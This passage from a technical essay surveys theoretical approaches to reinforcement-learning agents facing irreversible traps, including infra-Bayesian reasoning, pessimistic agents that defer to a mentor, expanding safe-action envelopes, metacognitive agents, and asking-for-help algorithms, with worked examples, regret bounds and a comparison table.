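Appel expected that a real agent would probably choose a mixed plan, acting normally at first and burning energy only if things started to go badly. This works if the enemy's first moves do limited damage, but it gives no protection if the first sign of trouble is a permanent loss.

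A third reader worried about an agent that understands most of physics but not one fundamental particle. It might treat data from that particle as the work of a hostile superintelligence and blow up the laboratory to stop it. Kosoy rejected the premise, because an infra-Bayesian agent starts with a prior over many laws rather than with Knightian uncertainty about everything it hasn't explained. Starting with such a prior makes the extreme response less likely, but the agent would still blow up the laboratory if its prior gave enough weight to laws under which doing so was the only way to save something.

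### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter study a related problem for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Its hypotheses are programs that predict the next observation, and some eventually stop making predictions. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. For example, a program might assign probability 0.4 to the next bit being 0 and 0.4 to its being 1, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

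Earlier work usually treated the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies and its history ends. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance. On that reading, the program defines a credal set of distributions in which the probability of a 0 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. They calculate expected reward with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the ordinary expectation, which here equals the lowest expected reward over that set.

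If rewards can't be negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the two readings of missing probability give the same value. The worst that can follow the last prediction is a reward of 0 forever, which is also what a dead agent gets. So an agent that plans for the worst avoids missing probability exactly as much as one that treats it as death.

The readings differ if the lowest possible reward is above 0. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with a safe and a risky action. With their rewards halved to fit between 0 and 1, the safe action gives 0.5. The risky action ends the history with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives 1. With $\gamma=0.5$, always playing safe is worth 0.5. If missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth

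$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^t}\times\frac{1}{2^t}=\frac13 ,$$

so the agent should play safe.

If missing probability means ignorance, the worst that can follow is the environment's lowest reward, 0.5, at every step. An agent that always takes the risk then gets at least 0.5 per step, plus another 0.5 at each step where the prediction hasn't failed. Always taking the risk is therefore worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac23$, so the worst-case rule prefers it. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the value would fall back to 1/3 and the agent would play safe. The rule thus protects the agent from death only if the agent's model includes an outcome as bad as death.

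When rewards are negative, treating missing probability as death is more dangerous than treating it as ignorance. An agent that gets $-1$ at every step while alive and 0 once dead does best by dying as soon as possible. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on such suicidal agents. If the agent instead treats missing probability as ignorance and plans for the worst, it expects to keep getting $-1$, so it gains nothing by making the predictions stop.

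Wyeth and Hutter write that reading missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify planning for the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead. The most common proposal, due to Ray Solomonoff, is roughly to ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the remaining predictions so that they add up to 1.

The choice can determine whether the agent takes an action like B. Suppose the agent's model always predicts 0.6 for C, but for B it predicts 0.9 forever with probability $1-w$ and leaves the remaining $w$ unassigned. In the worst case, B is worth $0.9(1-w)$, so the agent refuses it if $w$ is above 1/3. With Solomonoff's rescaling, B is worth 0.9 for any $w$ below 1, so the agent takes it even when $w$ is 0.99. If the model also leaves $w$ unassigned for C, the worst-case agent chooses B too.

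## What further assumptions give protection against traps?

In the B/C example, an agent that learns only from the results of its own actions can't tell L1 from L2 without taking the risk, whatever rule it uses to decide. To do better, it needs another source of information. The proposals so far rely on a mentor, actions already known to be safe, computation the agent does before it acts, or similarities between situations.

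### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that plans for the worst case among the environments it finds most probable. At each step, the agent shortlists environments in descending order of current probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across this shortlist.

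Suppose the agent gives L1 a probability of 0.9 and L2 a probability of 0.1. With $\beta=0.8$, the shortlist contains only L1, so the agent chooses B. With $\beta=0.95$, it contains both, and the agent chooses C because that guarantees 0.6. The shortlist works like the merged law, except that environments are removed from it when they become improbable.

An agent this cautious explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, but it has a prior over a countable set of possible ones. At each step, it samples an environment and a mentor policy from its current beliefs and calculates the policy's value in that environment. It lets the mentor act if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

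Suppose the agent with $\beta=0.95$ gives equal probability to a mentor who chooses B and a mentor who plays C. The probability that it draws L1 together with a mentor who chooses B is 0.45. That mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the agent can guarantee itself. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below 0.3 with probability 0.15, so the agent defers with a probability of about 0.07 per step. Once the mentor has played C, the agent knows that this mentor doesn't choose B, so it has no more reason to defer.

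Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually becomes at least as high as that of the mentor's policy, and that the probability of deferring tends to 0. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, $\mu$ the true environment and $w(\mu)$ its prior probability. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

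$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of a twin of the true environment, divided by $w(\mu)$. The twin behaves identically to the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, so no observation before $E$ can change the ratio of their probabilities. The true environment is unlikely to lose much of its probability, so the twin is unlikely to either, and a high enough $\beta$ keeps the twin on the shortlist. Every plan that causes $E$ at once then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore picks another plan or, if every plan is worth 0, asks the mentor.

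This helps only if the threshold $\beta$ is very high. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.1$, a $\beta$ of 0.99 gives an uninformative bound of 10, while a $\beta$ of 0.9999 gives 0.1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the probability of the true environment rises before the agent takes over. If that probability reaches 0.5, the bound with $\beta=0.9999$ falls to 0.002.

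The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it. A program only has to recognise $E$ within the computational limits that define the agent's hypothesis class. But the theorem applies to good events as well as disasters. If L1 is true and $E$ is the choice of B, then L2 is the twin, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent gives up 0.3 per step forever unless its mentor chooses B.

The agent can still improve on its mentor with actions the mentor has shown it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

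The performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current position. If the mentor leads the agent into Hell, the agent still satisfies the guarantee there, as it would satisfy asymptotic optimality. Cohen and Hutter also give no rate of convergence, and the agent is tractable only if its hypothesis class is very simple.

Both results assume that the true environment is in the class. Without this assumption, the warning may not stay on the shortlist. In the earlier example with even and odd bits, 100 pairs of bits multiplied the odds in favour of hypothesis B by about 3,000, even though B was wrong about the even bits. Suppose that hypothesis A, which was right about the even bits, had also warned of a trap, while B had not. Starting from equal odds, A's probability would have fallen to about 0.0003, and an agent with $\beta=0.999$ would have dropped A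 and its warning. With enough data, the same would happen for any $\beta$ below 1.

In the 2020 discussion, Cohen compared his agents with infra-Bayesian ones. Kosoy called infra-Bayesianism "to first approximation" orthogonal to traps and pointed out that Cohen's work assumes realizability. Cohen agreed that his theorems assume this, but said that he and Kosoy were proving very different sorts of things about similar objects. Kosoy agreed that both approaches maximise a minimum and said that there might be some way to merge them.

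Cohen's description seems right. For a fixed shortlist, his agent makes the same choice as an infra-Bayesian agent with one law built from the same environments. But his shortlist contains only environments that the agent can describe completely, while a law can also cover others.

### An expanding set of safe actions

An agent without a mentor may still know for certain that some actions are safe. By exploring with those, it could learn that other actions are safe, then use them to find still more. Kosoy calls this the expanding safety envelope.

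In her formal version, each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions for every state. An action is safe if it doesn't lower the best reward the agent can achieve in the long run. Each list may omit some safe actions but must include an optimal one. The agent may take only actions that are on the list of every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out.

Suppose, for example, that a robot is on the shore of a frozen lake. It earns 0.6 for each step it stays on the shore and 0.9 for each step on an island in the middle. Every other action earns nothing. The robot can tap the ice from the shore, step onto the ice nearby, drill a test hole there, or cross to the island. If the ice breaks, the robot sinks and never earns anything again. It has three hypotheses about the ice.

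| Action | Thick everywhere | Thick only near the shore | Thin everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the shore | safe | safe | safe |
| Tap the ice from the shore | safe | safe | safe |
| Step onto the near ice and drill | safe | safe | fatal |
| Cross to the island | safe | fatal | fatal |

The procedure then runs as follows if the ice is thick everywhere:

1. Staying and tapping are safe under all three hypotheses, so the robot may do either. It taps, and the ice sounds solid. This rules out thin ice everywhere.
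2. Stepping onto the near ice and drilling are safe under both remaining hypotheses. The robot drills and finds that the ice gets thicker towards the island. This rules out ice that is thick only near the shore.
3. Crossing is now safe under the only remaining hypothesis, so the robot walks to the island.

If the ice is thick, the cautious robot reaches the island two steps later than a robot that knew this and skipped the tap and the test hole, so its regret is at most $1.8(1-\gamma)$. If the ice is thick only near the shore, the robot spends four steps on tapping, stepping out, drilling and coming back, and its regret is at most $2.4(1-\gamma)$. If the ice is thin everywhere, the robot loses one step's reward. All three regrets tend to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1, so the class is learnable even though it contains many traps. In Kosoy's version the robot picks at random among the permitted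 actions, which takes longer but has the same effect.

Without the drill, the robot would still have two hypotheses after the tap, one under which crossing is safe and one under which it is fatal. No permitted action would distinguish them, so the robot would stay on the shore forever, like the agent that plays C. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore proposes comparing the agent only with the best policy that uses safe actions the agent can discover. The robot without a drill has no regret relative to that lower benchmark.

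Because optimism fails when there are traps, Kosoy suggests being optimistic only where the agent can resolve its uncertainty with little loss, and pessimistic elsewhere. The robot can assume the ice is solid when it taps, since a mistake loses it only one step, but it should assume the far ice is thin until it has drilled, because a mistake there would lose it everything. Kosoy doesn't expect this rule to produce Bayes-optimal behaviour, but thinks it may come close enough.

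The same rule could help with mistakes that the agent can undo only slowly, which Kosoy calls quasi-traps. Existing regret bounds depend on the slowest recovery anywhere in the model, even from states that a sensible agent would never enter. Kosoy expects that treating quasi-traps like traps would give much stronger bounds.

She also argues that the procedure is computationally manageable. Deciding whether an arbitrary prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard. But an efficient algorithm can determine whether the expanding envelope will leave the agent with no permitted action, and whether the agent will discover enough safe actions to find an optimal policy.

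With a rich prior, the agent has difficulty getting started because no action is safe under every hypothesis. Under one hypothesis with a tiny probability, tapping the ice makes the shore collapse, and under another, standing still does. The agent can ignore hypotheses below some probability, but it then takes real risks, and Kosoy expects that guaranteeing any kind of optimality would probably be intractable. Kosoy's agenda suggests the more modest goal of guaranteeing a minimum level of performance from whenever the agent's beliefs come close to a prior for which the procedure works. It presents this as a research direction and gives no regret bound.

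### Why planning with traps is hard

Bayes-optimal planning needs no known-safe actions, but as mentioned earlier, even approximating it is NP-hard when there are traps. A logic puzzle shows why.

An agent walks through $n$ rooms and sets a switch up or down in each. There are $m$ equally likely hypotheses, each a condition such as "switch 1 up, or switch 4 down, or switch 7 up". As soon as the agent makes one part of the condition true, it goes to Heaven and earns 1 forever. If it leaves the last room without doing so, it goes to Hell and earns 0 forever. Each hypothesis is deterministic and has only $n+2$ states, and an agent that knew the condition could satisfy it with one switch.

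The agent doesn't know the condition. While it is still walking, all it has learned is that none of its settings so far has worked. Its plan therefore amounts to a fixed list of $n$ settings, and its chance of reaching Heaven is the share of the $m$ conditions that this list satisfies. With two rooms and these four conditions, no list satisfies more than three:

- switch 1 up, or switch 2 up,
- switch 1 up, or switch 2 down,
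- switch 1 down, or switch 2 up,
- switch 1 down, or switch 2 down.

The Bayes-optimal agent then reaches Heaven with probability 3/4. For larger puzzles, finding the best list is MAX-SAT, an NP-hard problem. An efficient planner for agents with a long enough horizon would solve it.

Approximation is hard too. If each condition involves three different switches, setting the switches at random satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee satisfying noticeably more than 7/8 of the best possible number.

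The puzzle becomes trivial if Hell has a door back to the first room, even though the number and complexity of the hypotheses stay the same. The agent sets every switch up on its first walk and every switch down on its second. Each condition mentions at least one switch, so one of the two walks must satisfy it. The agent therefore reaches Heaven within about $2n$ steps, without solving any hard problem.

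NP-hardness doesn't rule out approximations that are useful in practice, or ones that achieve the best approximation ratio possible for an efficient algorithm. Kosoy's agenda suggests looking for such ratios for Bayesian planning. If the problem is even harder than NP, which the agenda leaves open, a neat result of this kind is less likely.

### Learning about computations first

Kosoy also proposes letting the agent study its planning problem before it acts. Her "metacognitive agent" can run arbitrary programs and observe their output, in addition to acting in the world. It learns what programs do in the same way it learns anything else.

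The key assumption is that running most programs does no irreversible harm. If so, the agent can experiment with computations as freely as with the levers of a bandit. In the switch puzzle, it could stay in the first room and run programs that test lists of settings, if waiting there is safe. According to the agenda, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour in the outside world. It may also learn ways to improve its own learning algorithm.

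This changes what the agent must describe exactly. An agent can state the hypothesis that the world follows a certain program without being able to run that program to the end, so its hypothesis class can contain the outside world as long as the world is computable. The agent remains uncertain about what the program does. The non-realizable part of the problem is now the complete truth about all computations, which is uncomputable. Kosoy's agenda allows the agent to have infra-Bayesian beliefs about it.

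One possible starting point is the theory of learning finite automata, which are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Algorithms can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if they can run it on inputs of their choice and can also propose a description and receive an input on which it is wrong. A metacognitive agent can run programs directly. It can get counterexamples by using its current description to answer questions about a program's output, since each wrong answer reveals an input on which the description fails. The number of mistakes is then at most polynomial in the number of states.

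Logical induction, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, also deals with beliefs about computations. Kosoy thinks it isn't enough on its own because it concerns only beliefs and not success in the world, gives no useful learning rates, and learns from a fixed sequence of theorems instead of choosing which programs to run.

No regret bound exists yet for metacognitive agents, and even a perfect metacognitive agent would still face the B/C problem. L1 and L2 are simple, and working out the best plan takes one line of arithmetic, but the agent lacks a fact about the world that no amount of computation can supply.

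### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An advisor can supply that fact. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can hand individual decisions to an advisor. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, and each describes both a Markov decision process and the advisor's policy. Under each hypothesis, the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a fixed positive probability of taking an optimal action. The agent acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls too low. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore cuts the regret bound to a tenth and allows ten times as many delegations.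 The agent approaches optimal behaviour even if the advisor takes the optimal action only occasionally.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of environments. In each round, their agent faces a situation, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either acts or asks a mentor. Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$ in round $t$. The agent's chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The agent does not observe the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

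Instead of a prior, Plaut and colleagues use an assumption they call local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The left side is the difference in safety between what the mentor would do here and what the mentor did in the other situation. If $L=1$ and what the mentor would do here is perfectly safe, an agent that copies what the mentor did in a situation 0.01 away survives the round with probability at least 0.99. The assumption excludes cases where a tiny difference between situations makes a copied action fatal.

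Local generalization isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrary, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret that tends to 1. For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from 0 at the edges to 1/20,000 in the middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Over a million rounds with random situations, an agent that asks 1,000 times gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections, where it must guess. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions there, with an average risk of 1/40,000. Its chance of survival is about $e^{-11}$, or less than 1 in 50,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

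The mentor's policy therefore has to come from a known class that is simple enough for a learner to predict when no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues measure its complexity by a dimension $d$. For some classes, the situations must also be spread out, so that none is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. Their agent then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it, and draws a policy at random according to the weights.
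2. With a small probability it asks the mentor anyway, and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. If the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a nearby situation, it asks for help. Otherwise, it takes the action.

The weights keep down the number of wrong actions, and the check for nearby situations limits the risk of each one. With two actions, the expected regret is

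$$O\Bigl(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\Bigr),$$

and the expected number of questions is

$$O\Bigl(T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\bigl(\tfrac d\sigma\log T+\mathrm{diam}^n\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{diam}$ is the largest distance between any two situations the agent meets.

With $n=1$ and a billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes, each within a distance of one millionth from a situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If $L=1$, the total risk from these mistakes is about 0.001. The agent asks the mentor about 32 million times, or in 3% of the rounds. The total risk tends to 0 as the horizon grows, whereas ordinary regret bounds only guarantee that the average loss per round tends to 0.

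In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to decision processes with rewards, traps and infinitely many states, where the agent must also earn reward. Regret is now the mentor's total expected reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. If the agent is in Hell and the mentor would be in Heaven, regret grows by a full unit at every step, so earlier errors continue to count.

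The same kind of algorithm works, if local generalization holds for the probabilities of the next state. Each borrowed action then changes those probabilities very little. If the changes over the whole run add up to at most $\delta$, the states the agent visits have nearly the same distribution as the mentor's at every step, and the agent loses at most about $\delta T$ in total. The regret is of order

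$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} ,$$

ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on $T$, and so is the number of questions. For $n=1$ and 100 million steps, both are about a million, or 1%. The rates get much worse in higher dimensions. To halve the average regret, the agent needs a horizon 16 times as long if $n=1$, but about 4 million times as long if $n=10$.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, this agent asks its mentor before the first step and goes wherever the mentor would go. In the B/C example, it plays C if the mentor plays C. If L1 is true and the mentor doesn't know it, the agent earns 0.6 forever and has no regret, because the mentor earns no more. Kosoy's delegating agent could do better, but only because its advisor sometimes takes the optimal action.

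These results come closest to protection from traps in a non-realizable setting. Plaut and colleagues need no prior over environments, and in their catastrophe model an adversary can choose each situation based on everything that has happened so far. They still need a realizability assumption, but it applies to the mentor's policy, which must belong to the known class. A policy is much simpler to describe than the world, though a human mentor's policy may not be simple.

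The agent must also judge perfectly how far a new situation is from those it has seen. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar data, which remains a major open problem in machine learning. In the version with rewards, the agent must also observe the complete state. This is a strong requirement for an agent smaller than its world, because two situations can look identical to it, and an action that is safe in one might be fatal in the other.

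### Has anyone added laws to these methods?

No published theorem seems to combine infra-Bayesian hypotheses with any of these methods. The nearest recent attempt is the 2026 trap bandit of Aryal and colleagues, but nothing in it is irreversible. Their agent also has no mentor and no known-safe actions. They leave decisions over several steps to future work, some of which has begun.

The existing proofs don't carry over automatically. Cohen and Hutter's argument tracks the probability of the true environment as observations come in. A true law may allow many different probabilities for the same observation, so the agent can't track the law's probability in the same way. The safety envelope would require an action to be safe whatever Murphy does within the law. If the robot's law leaves the result of the test hole open, Murphy can let the drill find thick ice when the ice ahead is thin, so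 the robot can never declare the crossing safe.

The table compares the methods as they stand.

| Method | Must the truth be in the class? | What the designer must know about traps | Outside help | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter, pessimism | yes, both the environment and the mentor's policy | the mentor avoids them | mentor, with a probability of asking that tends to 0 | eventually at least the mentor's value from the current situation; probably no new kind of event unless the mentor causes it |
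| Expanding safety envelope | yes | some safe actions under each hypothesis, with enough overlap to start | none | none proved; the aim is to match the best policy that uses discoverable safe actions |
| Metacognitive agents | yes for the outside world, no for computations | running programs is mostly harmless | none | none proved; the aim is nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour |
| Kosoy, delegation | yes, in a finite list | the advisor never enters one | advisor, about $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times | regret of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ against the optimal policy |
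| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | no for the environment, yes for the mentor's policy | the mentor's actions are about as safe in similar situations | mentor, in a share of rounds that tends to 0 | chance of survival approaches the mentor's |
| Plaut and colleagues, earning reward | no for the transition probabilities, yes for the mentor's policy | the mentor's actions have similar effects in similar states | mentor, in a share of steps that tends to 0 | average reward approaches the mentor's |
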